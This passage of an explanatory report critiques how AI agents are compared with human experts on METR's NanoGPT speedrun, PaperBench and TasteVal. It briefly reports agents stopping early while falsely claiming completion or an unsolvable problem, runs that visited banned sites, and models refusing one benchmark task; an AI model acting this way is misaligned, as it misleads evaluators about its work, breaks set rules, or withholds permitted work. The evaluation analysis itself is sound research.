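Jaffe and Sherburn are more favourable to agents, writing that they now approach the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on optimisation tasks close to frontier work. They cite a July 2026 study by Tom Cunningham and colleagues at METR, which compares the cost-effectiveness of agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive records have made training 33 times faster.

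The study measures the expenditure horizon, the spending level at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value until spending reaches that level, after which the person is.

METR estimated the cost of past human improvements rather than recruiting baseliners. Two prolific contributors gave details of six of their records, which took about 140 hours and added up to a 9.8% improvement, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours spent on every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates were too low overall (for one record, about 7 hours when the contributor remembered 40), so METR multiplied them by 1.58. It settled on 16 hours per 1% improvement and, at $150 an hour, rounded the cost to $2,500 per 1%.

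METR then ran six models once each, starting from record 78, set in March 2026. Each had five days and up to $10,000 for model use and computing. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 would buy a speedup of about 4% from human contributors. The agents were better value than human contributors only until spending reached $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

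Those figures are very sensitive to the estimate of human cost, as METR showed by recalculating them with a lower and a higher one.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Expenditure horizon, Opus 4.8 | Expenditure horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true cost of a human record is probably above $2,500, which would favor the agents. METR's estimate leaves out people who tried and never set a record, the published research that some records drew on, and about 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over a year thinking and talking about the contest. That contributor needed 70 hours for his first record, which comes to $10,500 at $150 an hour, so an agent would probably stay ahead of a newcomer for much longer than it stays ahead of an experienced contributor.

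Other conditions counted against the agents too. METR gave each of them 32 chips to use continuously, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more economical setup would cut the cost a lot but probably not raise the largest speed-up the agents reached. The human cost figure left out computing, but this matters less because the two contributors spent only around $300 per record on it. Record 78 also included some improvements that agents had already made, so there may have been fewer easy ones left for the next agent to find.

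METR credited the agents with every improvement that survived re-testing, but the speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected some changes as too brittle, including one that froze part of the model when it had almost reached the target. Counting only the acceptable changes would reduce the gains to about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5.

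Contamination probably didn't help the agents much. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", but METR left those runs out of its results. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none of them could describe any.

A narrower version of Jaffe and Sherburn's statement holds. On one task with a clear score, the best agents METR tested were about as cost-effective as experienced contributors for the first few thousand dollars, then fell well behind. METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had minimal effect on progress in the speedrun.

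### Newer agents and larger budgets

The crossing point moves to larger budgets if newer agents take longer to level off, and there are signs that they do. On NanoGPT, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 soon stopped improving, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept gaining into the thousands of dollars. Each doubling of spending on these newer agents added roughly the same amount. By contrast, METR estimates that each extra $2,500 of human work adds another 1%. If both patterns continued, the agents would eventually fall behind, because each gain of the same size costs them twice as much as the one before.

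Jaffe and Sherburn also found that newer models make better use of a long run. In the last 10 of 40 hours of computing, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen solution, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. After the full 40 hours, Opus 5.5 scored above the best expert attempts on average, so the 2024 pattern, in which agents lead early and lose later, did not hold for that model on those tasks.

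A low spending limit can hide this kind of progress, and a failure may reflect the limit more than the agent's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on seven benchmarks with different limits on tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that success rates on software engineering rose by about 25% when the limit went from one million to ten million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones. Extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code, and helped little on a set of medical tasks.

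The institute's data also suggest that agents lose some of their price advantage on longer tasks. Agents used thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. Between the minute-long and hour-long tasks, the cost of a person rises 60-fold, while the number of tokens rises about a thousandfold. These figures are only orders of magnitude, and token prices can fall, but an agent that is very cheap on short tasks could become expensive on long ones.

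OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents in October was worth $2,400 at the list prices OpenAI charges customers, and that the 90th percentile was $23,000. An eight-hour day at METR's assumed wage costs $1,200, so an outside laboratory paying list prices would spend twice that wage to match the median researcher's use. OpenAI's own cost may be well below list price.

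Agents in published tests often get much less money than the experts. TasteVal's best agent cost $282 a run, about a thirtieth as much as an expert's attempt, and Jaffe and Sherburn think agents could do significantly better with the experts' budget. The institute's results support this for recent models. The NanoGPT results are a reason for caution, because extra money helps little once an agent has found most of the improvements it can.

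### How pay and familiarity affect human times

METR also bases its time horizons on measured human hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates a task's difficulty by how long people took to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the human baseliners were slow, the tasks look too long and the agents look more capable than they are.

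Most of the tasks came from a collection called HCAST, for which METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional contacts. They made 563 attempts. Witkin points out that the time-horizon study used only 97 of the HCAST tasks and 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Leaving out failed and abandoned attempts probably understates the agents, for the same reason as in *Think Fast*. (The two totals cover different sets of tasks, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a success rate.)

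Witkin's main objection to the timings is that METR paid baseliners $50–$100 an hour, so they earned more by taking longer. METR also offered two bonuses to discourage this. Anyone who completed a task got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time baseliners spent on it. The fastest person to complete it got a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

For a task that takes four hours on average and pays $80 an hour, the bonuses are $160 for success and $320 for being fastest. Someone who wins in three hours earns $720, made up of $240 in wages and $480 in bonuses. Someone who succeeds in five hours without winning earns $560. Working fast therefore pays for a person with a good chance of coming first, but a person with no such chance would earn more by taking six hours ($640) than by finishing in four ($480).

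Witkin is therefore right that the scheme gives some people a reason to go slowly, though a weaker one than hourly pay alone would. Baseliners gain from working slowly only when they have no other work to take. If another task is waiting, they can finish early, move on to it, earn the same hourly rate and try for new bonuses.

Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that a METR author has replied to critics of the method and thinks the central findings withstand the criticism. There is a good argument that the trend, at least, does. If poor incentives had doubled the time humans took on every task, all the time horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but they would still grow at the same rate. With horizons doubling every four months, correcting the error would mean that agents reach any given horizon four months later. The trend would be wrong only if the distortion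 differed between short and long tasks, which is possible because people have more room to waste time on long ones.

Overestimating time horizons would do more damage to claims about agents' present ability. If measured horizons were double the true ones, an agent measured at four hours would have a true horizon of two hours, and the claim that it can do half a day's work would be wrong.

Familiarity with the task raises a similar problem. AI Engineer, in an account of a 2025 conference, describes METR's baseliners as relevant experts with little context on the task. An engineer who maintains a program already knows where things are and what people have tried, as the NanoGPT contributor did by the time he could set a record in ten minutes. A time measured on outsiders is a fair guide to what a new contractor would need, but it overstates how long the people who already do the job would take,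 which favours the agent when it is compared with them.

Timing people directly also gets more expensive as agents improve. Having three people attempt a 40-hour task would cost $6,000–$12,000 at METR's hourly rates, before bonuses. METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their times as estimates. Estimates avoid the problem of slow or badly paid baseliners, but they depend on someone's judgement of how long the work would take, and the NanoGPT study shows that such judgements can be far off.

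## Paper replication: the PaperBench human baseline

Replicating a machine learning paper takes an expert at least several days, which is longer than most timed trials allow. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents rebuild the results of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) without the original code. They also recruited people to try some of the same papers, and concluded that models did not yet outperform the people. Later that year, in *DeepCode*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind FM Agent) claimed that their agent surpassed PhD-level experts on the same benchmark. Both claims rest on the same human trial, whose main score covers only three papers.

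### From a paper to a score

The agent gets the paper and notes from its authors that clear up anything vague. It has to write all the code for the experiments and a script that runs everything. It may search the web, but may not open sites on a banned list, which covers the authors' code and other replications. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI searched the agents' logs for those sites, found 10 violations in 646 runs and gave the offending runs a score of zero.

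When an attempt ends, the evaluators copy the code to a clean machine with one GPU and run the script there. This lets them distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in. They allowed up to 12 hours for each run, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most ran only a small part of the experiments.

For each paper, one of the original authors helped write a list of requirements in the form of a tree. Broad aims at the top split into narrower ones, until each item at the bottom is something a submission can simply pass or fail. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these items, and the agent never sees them. They come in three types:

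- Code items ask whether the code appears to implement something correctly.
- Execution items ask whether a particular step ran when the evaluators started the script.
- Result items ask whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

Each item has a weight that reflects its importance within its branch. At every level up to the top, a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Here is an invented tree with two branches.

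| Branch (weight) | Item | Type | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (2) | New model | Code | 2 | Pass |
| Method (2) | Training procedure | Code | 1 | Pass |
| Method (2) | Older model for comparison | Code | 1 | Fail |
| Main experiment (3) | Program for the experiment | Code | 1 | Pass |
| Main experiment (3) | Experiment ran to the end | Execution | 1 | Fail |
| Main experiment (3) | New model beats the older one | Result | 2 | Fail |

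The method branch scores (2 + 1) / 4 = 0.75, and the experiment branch scores 1 / 4 = 0.25. The whole submission scores (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25) / 5 = 0.45, or 45%, although it reproduced no results.

PaperBench's main score is the average over papers, so a paper with 1,963 items counts as much as one with 69. The benchmark has 8,316 items in total, which makes its sample of 20 papers seem much larger than it is.

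### A model as the judge

Grading one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, at a cost of about $66 per submission. To check its grading, they had people grade attempts at five papers and compared the results. The model's F1 score was 0.83. F1 combines the share of the model's passes that were correct with the share of items deserving a pass that it passed. A perfect judge would score 1, and random marking scored 0.49. The model's accuracy was also 0.83, so it disagreed with the human graders on about one item in six.

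Errors of this size don't necessarily invalidate a comparison. Suppose the judge misgrades one in six of the items that should pass and one in six of those that should fail, for both agents and people. If all items have equal weight, a submission that truly passes a share t of them will appear to pass 5t/6 + (1 − t)/6 = 1/6 + 2t/3. A true gap of 20 points would then appear as about 13. On average, random errors like these shrink the measured gap but can't reverse it.

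A consistent bias, such as scoring code too highly because it looks complete, would be more serious. The judge was weakest on code items, with an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.82 for execution and 0.94 for results. Starace and colleagues did not test the judge on submissions designed to fool it, leaving that to later work.

### Eight people and four papers

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning from universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. Applicants had to pass a CV screen and a technical test. The recruits made three independent attempts at each of four papers, and each person worked on the papers they felt most confident about replicating.

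They worked part-time and had up to four weeks. They received the same materials as the agents and nearly the same instructions. Most also had the same type of GPU, but four of the attempts used a faster one. They could use any software, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, but could not visit the banned sites. After the first week, Starace and colleagues evaluated the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue.

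The hours come from timesheets and include any time when an experiment ran unattended overnight, so a 48-hour attempt may contain much less than 48 hours of human work. Counting this time is fair to both sides because an agent's clock also runs during its experiments.

On three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 averaged 26.6%. The main comparison leaves out a fourth paper, on which the human attempt ended at 24 hours.

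The human score looks low for experts working on papers of their choice. The breakdown by type of item shows why.

| Type of item | Best human attempts, 3 papers | o1 with 36 hours, 20 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.4% | 42.4% |
| Execution | 20.4% | 7.4% |
| Results | 8.9% | 1.4% |

The experts wrote most of the code that the papers called for, but they matched only 8.9% of the results. An agent could equal the human baseline on PaperBench and still fail to reproduce nearly everything a paper reports. (The columns cover different sets of papers, so the gaps between them are only approximate.)

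### When the people overtook o1

Starace and colleagues let o1 work for 36 hours, graded its code as it stood after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours, and compared these scores with the human scores on all four papers. The model was ahead early on, but it made most of its progress in the first hour and then largely levelled off. The people started slowly but were ahead after 24 hours.

This is the same crossing that METR found on RE-Bench. Had the trial stopped at 12 hours, o1 would probably have won.

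Extra time did little for o1, which averaged 24.4% on all 20 papers with 12 hours and 26.0% with 36. Starace and colleagues describe agents that wrote good plans but didn't carry them out. They also report that every model except Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming to have finished or to have hit a problem it couldn't solve.

### Was the human lead real?

Several conditions favoured the people. Most obviously, their score came from the best of three attempts, whereas o1's was an average. In the results Starace and colleagues published for every 12-hour run, o1 averaged 20.0% on the three papers. Taking its best run on each paper raises this to 25.6%.

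The 26.6% presumably comes from the 36-hour runs, since it is well above the 12-hour average. If best-of-3 helped those runs as much as the shorter ones, o1 would score between 32% and 34%, depending on whether the gain is a fixed 5.6 points or a proportional increase of a little over a quarter. The human lead would then shrink from about 15 points to between seven and nine.

A harsher test takes the agents' best run on each paper, chosen after the scores are known, from all the runs that Starace and colleagues list. They tried six models, three of them with two different scaffolds, for a total of 27 runs of up to 12 hours on each of the three papers. The best runs average 32.5%.

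| Agents' score on the three papers | Agents | Best human attempts |
|---|---|---|
| o1, average of three 12-hour runs | 20.0% | 41.4% |
| o1, best of three 12-hour runs | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| o1, as reported | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Any model, best of 27 12-hour runs | 32.5% | 41.4% |
| o1, best of three 36-hour runs (estimate) | 32–34% | 41.4% |

Comparing humans and agents at equal cost doesn't help the agents either. A 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400. Starace and colleagues put an expert grader's time at $100 an hour. At that rate, 48 hours of human work would cost $4,800, enough for 12 runs of o1, which would be unlikely to do better than the best of 27.

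The effect of the rule about continuing after week one depends on the comparison. The rule favours the people over one agent attempt chosen at random, because only the most promising human attempt continued for the remaining weeks. But it may have lowered the human score compared with a full best-of-3, since someone who was behind after a week could have finished first. Leaving one paper out of the final comparison might also have helped the people. If the attempt at that paper ended early because it was going badly, dropping it raised the human average.

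Help from AI could account for more of the remaining gap than any of this. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT and Copilot, so the size of their effect is unknown, but people could quite possibly have scored seven to nine points lower without them. The slow start suggests that people didn't just submit code an assistant had written from the paper, because o1 working alone had a good score within an hour. Because the people had AI help, the trial is biased towards them as a test of whether an agent beats an unaided person.

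The agents' scaffolds probably limited their scores too. When a modified scaffold stopped o1 from finishing early and told it to work step by step, its 20-paper average rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. The same change lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%, and Starace and colleagues suspect that different prompts might have put Claude ahead of o1. They present their agents as a first attempt rather than the limit of what the models could do.

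On the other hand, working part-time may have hurt the human participants, who had to remember where they had left off after every break. Starace and colleagues don't report what they paid participants or whether good work earned a bonus. A flat fee would have favoured the agents, because it would have given participants less reason to do well.

A narrower version of the 2025 claim holds. On three papers, the best of three specialists, given 48 hours and AI assistants, beat every agent that Starace and colleagues tested. The claim doesn't hold for attempts of a few hours, when o1 was ahead. The trial also doesn't show whether the people would have won without AI, or how much experts' scores vary. The 41.4% is the average of three attempts, one per paper, and has no margin of error.

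### Two comparisons that go wrong

PaperBench is expensive to run, so Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev. It keeps only the code items and skips the run on a clean machine. This cuts grading costs by about 85% and means the agent doesn't need a GPU.

It also makes the scores much higher. In the invented tree above, dropping the execution and result items leaves the method branch at 0.75 but raises the experiment branch to 1, since its only code item passed. If the branches keep their weights, the submission now scores (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 1) / 5 = 90%, up from 45% for the same work.

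On the code-only version of PaperBench, o1 scored 43.4%, 29 points below the 72.4% that people scored on code items. The overall human baseline of 41.4% is not comparable to o1's score because it also includes execution and result items, on which everyone did badly.

A good code score isn't strong evidence of a good full score. For o1, the correlation between the two was 0.48, so differences in the code score account for only about a quarter of the variation in the full score. Starace and colleagues recommend the code-only version as a rough first indication.

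The second mistake is to compare an agent's average over 20 papers with a human score on three. Li and colleagues do this in their introduction, where they compare code scores of 42.4% for o1 and 72.4% for human experts.

Comparing an agent's average over all 20 papers with a human score on three can favor either side, because papers differ so much in difficulty. O1's 12-hour average ranged from 9.8% on one paper to 46.6% on another. It scored 24.4% over all 20 papers but 20.0% on the three in the human trial, so the wider average overstates its score on those three by about four points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the difference is smaller, 21.0% against 19.4%. These differences don't matter when humans lead by 30 points, but they could change the result of a close comparison.

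*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) presents a way of supplying agents with working code from related papers, and doesn't claim that they beat people. Its best average score, 60.3%, isn't directly comparable with the human baseline of 41.4% because it is a code-only score on five papers.

Three of its five papers were also in the human trial, so the scores on those three can be compared fairly. Its best agent, which ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in a scaffold called PaperCoder, averaged 64.4% on them, compared with 72.4% for the humans. Both scores use the best of three attempts at each paper, as judged by o3-mini. On this comparison, the agent is eight points behind the humans, not 19 points ahead as it appeared to be.

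### DeepCode's claim to surpass experts

Li and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong, avoided both mistakes in their main comparison with people. Their agent, DeepCode, first turns a paper into a detailed plan. It then writes the code one file at a time, keeping short summaries of the finished files for the model to refer to, and runs the code to find and fix errors. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepCode averaged 75.9% on the code-only version for the three papers in the human trial, compared with the human score of 72.4%.

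A table in the same paper gives 76.7% instead, and the individual runs support this higher figure. For two of the three papers, the average Li and colleagues report is lower than the actual average of the runs listed beside it, and using those lower averages gives 75.9%.

The comparison is unfair to DeepCode in one respect, because it sets the agent's average run against the best human attempt. Using the best of three attempts for both raises DeepCode's score.

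| Comparison on the three papers, code items only | Agent | Best human attempts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCoder with added code, best of 3 | 64.4% | 72.4% | −8.0 |
| DeepCode, average of 3 | 76.7% | 72.4% | +4.3 |
| DeepCode, best of 3 | 80.4% | 72.4% | +8.0 |

The 4.3-point lead is about as large as the uncertainty Li and colleagues give for their average (±3.9). The eight-point lead is more convincing and comes from equal numbers of attempts.

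But the two sides had different tasks. The people had to get their experiments running and match the paper's results, and 72.4% is their score on the code part alone. DeepCode ran its programs to find mistakes, but it was graded only on its code, not on whether the programs reproduced the results. If the people had known that only the code counted, they could have spent all 48 hours on it and could plausibly have scored eight points higher.

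The judge, o3-mini, is another source of doubt, because it was least reliable on code items, the only ones a code-only comparison uses. The three papers have 468 code items in total, enough for random errors to mostly cancel out, but a bias toward one style of code would not. DeepCode plans its files and documentation systematically, while a researcher in a hurry may not, and o3-mini reads the documentation along with the code. It is unknown whether this affected the scores, but human graders could check by marking both sets of submissions without knowing who wrote them.

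Contamination could also have favoured DeepCode. Code for almost all 20 papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for this code to be in the training data of early 2025 models, but warned that later models might have trained on it. Li and colleagues blocked the original code during web searches, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 may still have seen it in training. They also found that giving this model example code from related projects barely improved its score, and suggest that its training had already covered the usual ways of implementing such methods. That could reflect general skill or memory of these particular papers, and their experiment can't separate the two.

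The result also depends heavily on the scaffold. On a reinforcement learning paper from the human trial, DeepCode scored 84% in its first run, while two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Cursor, scored 63% with the same model. The scaffold also needs a strong model. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepCode scored only 48% to 57% on the three papers. The claim is therefore about one combination of model and scaffold.

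The claim holds for scores, since o3-mini gave DeepCode's code for three papers higher marks than the code in the best human attempts. The evidence doesn't settle whether DeepCode would beat experts who had only been asked for code. Li and colleagues didn't test whether it replicates research better than people do, so there is no evidence here that it does. If the relation that Starace and colleagues found for o1 applied to DeepCode, a code score of 76.7% would correspond to a full score of about 39.5%, slightly below the human 41.4%. This estimate is very rough, because the correlation is weak and o1 is a different agent, but it shows that a higher score on code need not mean a higher score on the full task.

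### Scores without a human comparison

OpenAI has continued to use PaperBench in the safety reports that accompany its models. In November 2025, it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the ten of the benchmark's 20 papers that need less than 10 GB of outside data. The model had no web access, and its score came from single attempts rather than the best of several. It did better than any earlier OpenAI model. A month later, *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported a further improvement for GPT-5.2-Codex under the same conditions.

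Neither report compares these scores with people's. OpenAI doesn't name the ten papers, so readers can't tell how many of the three from the human trial are among them. Comparing either score with 41.4% would repeat the mistake of comparing results on different sets of papers. It would also put the models at a disadvantage, because they had no web access and the people in the trial could search freely. In the December report, OpenAI judged from all its research tests that GPT-5.2-Codex was not yet equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer.

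To show fairly that an agent has passed the human baseline, evaluators would have to use the full version of PaperBench, the same three papers and the best of three attempts. They would also have to examine the result items, where people had the most room to improve. Newer tests put more weight on results. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the idea to 12 areas of research and builds each task around a scientific claim that evaluators can check. They rerun the agent's code and score its output against a hidden list of requirements, so an agent can't get credit just for saying it reproduced the finding.

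## Experiment design: the claim that a model beats recruited experts

Choosing which experiments to run is a large part of original research, whereas someone replicating a paper already knows which to run. Researchers call the ability to choose well "research taste". Jaffe and Sherburn, who work at P-Zero Research and also helped build MLE-bench, divide it into picking a problem worth solving, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their benchmark, TasteVal, gives everyone the problem and tests the other two skills. According to its abstract, Claude Opus 5.5 exceeds the expert baseline.

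On MLE-bench and PaperBench, an agent can gain an advantage by writing code quickly, even if its ideas are ordinary. TasteVal is designed to remove that advantage by having the same coding agent run everyone's experiments.

### A researcher who can't write code

The person or model under test plays the Researcher, who only describes experiments. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and sends back a report. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether its instructions come from a person or a model. The Researcher can't see the code, but can watch measurements while an experiment runs, cancel it, or ask another model, the Liaison, how the work is going.

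Two more models act as monitors. One rejects an experiment if its description includes programming instructions for the Coder, or leaves out so much that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other rejects a report if it contains test scores or suggestions for what to try next.

The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published the instructions for one they didn't use. In that task, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion. The pool is raw web text in nine languages, full of menus, cookie notices and spam. The Researcher can't change the small language model trained on the selection or its training program, apart from settings such as the learning rate. The score is the model's average error on clean text in the nine languages, which all count equally.

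The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, so the Zulu text would have to repeat more than four times. The Researcher must decide whether that repetition is worth the space, which pages to throw out and how to order the rest. In a sample exchange, the Researcher starts with an equal split and no filtering as a baseline for later experiments.

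Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Chip time counts only while the chip is busy, so thinking between experiments doesn't use any. Experiments run one at a time. After each experiment that produces a solution, the Researcher sees that solution's score on validation data. The final result is the score on hidden test data for the solution the Researcher has marked as official.

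Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and haven't released them, so contamination is much less of a concern than with old Kaggle contests or published papers. But this also means outsiders can't inspect the tasks or repeat the comparison.

### The experts

The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn give the experts' fields and employers but not their seniority. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) cautions that they may not represent the most experienced researchers.

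Before the attempt, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. The median expert then worked for 67 hours, which comes to about $8,000 at the average pay of $119 an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn don't mention any bonus for a good result, and if there was none, that would favour the models. The rules reduced this problem, because every Researcher was supposed to use the whole chip budget rather than stop after a decent first result.

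At least two experts attempted each task, with the same budgets and the same Coder as the models. They could search the web, and the Coder gave them AI help with programming, but they were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

People and models worked differently. The best human attempts averaged 49 proposed experiments each, while Opus 5.5 averaged 24. People typically changed one thing per experiment, whereas Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one. In the logs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same run, and later discarded any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result is significant. A model can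 evidently finish with a better solution despite this weakness.

### How the compute multiplier works

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the chip time the experts take to reach a score divided by the chip time the model takes to reach the same score. In the paper's example, the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours. The model passes 1.0 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. The model's final score of 1.5 is a separate measure and doesn't change the multiplier.

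If the model finishes behind the experts, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if a model ends at 0.6 after 40 hours and the experts reached 0.6 after 10, its multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the experts would have needed about 2.8 hours to match its 40-hour score.

Whoever finishes behind counts as having used all 40 hours, even if their last improvement came much earlier. When two attempts are nearly equal, a small difference in result can therefore change the multiplier a lot. Suppose a model and an expert both reach 1.00 at hour 25, and one of them gains another 0.01 before the end. The model's multiplier is 40 / 25 = 1.6 if the model makes that gain, and 25 / 40 = 0.63 if the expert does. The rule has some logic, since the side that finished behind had 15 more hours and could do no better. But it favours whichever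 side finishes ahead, which on average was Opus 5.5. So a multiplier of 2.30 doesn't necessarily mean the experts took 2.3 times as long to reach their best result.

The figure of 2.30 is also partly indirect. Once a model has passed the experts' best score, a direct comparison measures only how quickly it reached that score, not how far it went beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and multiply the result by Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts. For example, if a new model were 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were 1.5 times as efficient as the experts, the new model's figure would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

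They estimate the ratio between Opus 5.0 and the experts separately for each task, using models close enough in ability to be compared with both. The estimates vary up to ninefold across tasks. The method also depends on each task's ratio being the same at low and high scores. The final score needs no such conversion, so it is more direct evidence of whether Opus 5.5 beat the experts.

### What the models scored

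Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. On both measures below, a score of 1 matches the best expert attempts, and 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |
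| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 (0.91 to 1.35) |
| Best expert attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.37) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31 to 1.09) | 0.92 (0.71 to 1.15) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 (0.39 to 0.98) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose intervals lie wholly above 1. It and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated everyone's results on the other seven, Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.25 (1.16 to 4.29) and Fable 5.1's was 1.68 (0.76 to 3.81). Fable 5.1's interval includes 1, so the data are consistent with a model somewhat less efficient than the experts or one almost four times as efficient. The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 also include 1. The claim to have beaten the experts therefore applies only to Opus 5.5, though it would be surprising if the other models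 were far behind the experts.

The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. With only eight tasks, the average depends a lot on which ones are included. For this reason, Jaffe and Sherburn say they are more confident in the trend across models than in any particular model's multiplier.

### Doubling every three months, or every fifteen

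Since 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Before that, it doubled every 14.0 months. The final score has doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) since 2023, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no statistically significant change in its pace.

These numbers come from the same runs. They differ because progress on a task slows down, so the last small gains take much of the time. Here is an invented record of an expert's attempt, with the multiplier a model would get if it finished its 40 hours at each score.

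| Expert's chip time | Expert's score | Multiplier for a model that finishes there |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.60 | 5 / 40 = 0.13 |
| 10 hours | 0.80 | 10 / 40 = 0.25 |
| 20 hours | 0.90 | 20 / 40 = 0.50 |
| 40 hours | 1.00 | 40 / 40 = 1.00 |

If a model's final score rises from 0.80 to 1.00, the score improves by 25% but the compute multiplier quadruples. The actual results show a similar difference between the two measures. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose 3.9-fold, while the final score rose 24%. From Opus 5.0 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose 78%, while the final score rose only 3%.

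If a laboratory wants the same result sooner, the compute multiplier is the relevant measure. A multiplier of 2 means getting that result in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean getting it with half as many chips, because every TasteVal attempt used one chip and ran one experiment at a time. If the laboratory wants the best solution it can get in 40 hours, progress has been much slower than the three-month figure suggests.

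The faster figure has influenced at least one prominent forecast. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks self-improving AI is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He based this partly on TasteVal and partly on recent AI results in mathematics. Exame's report on the forecast gives both doubling times and points out that a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean the model is 2.3 times as good a researcher.

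Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI progress might speed up. With the TasteVal trend, the model's probability of a runaway acceleration driven by better research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes that the trend will continue, that it holds for the large parallel experiments at leading laboratories, and that the skills TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. The final scores show no recent acceleration to extrapolate.

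### Were the conditions fair?

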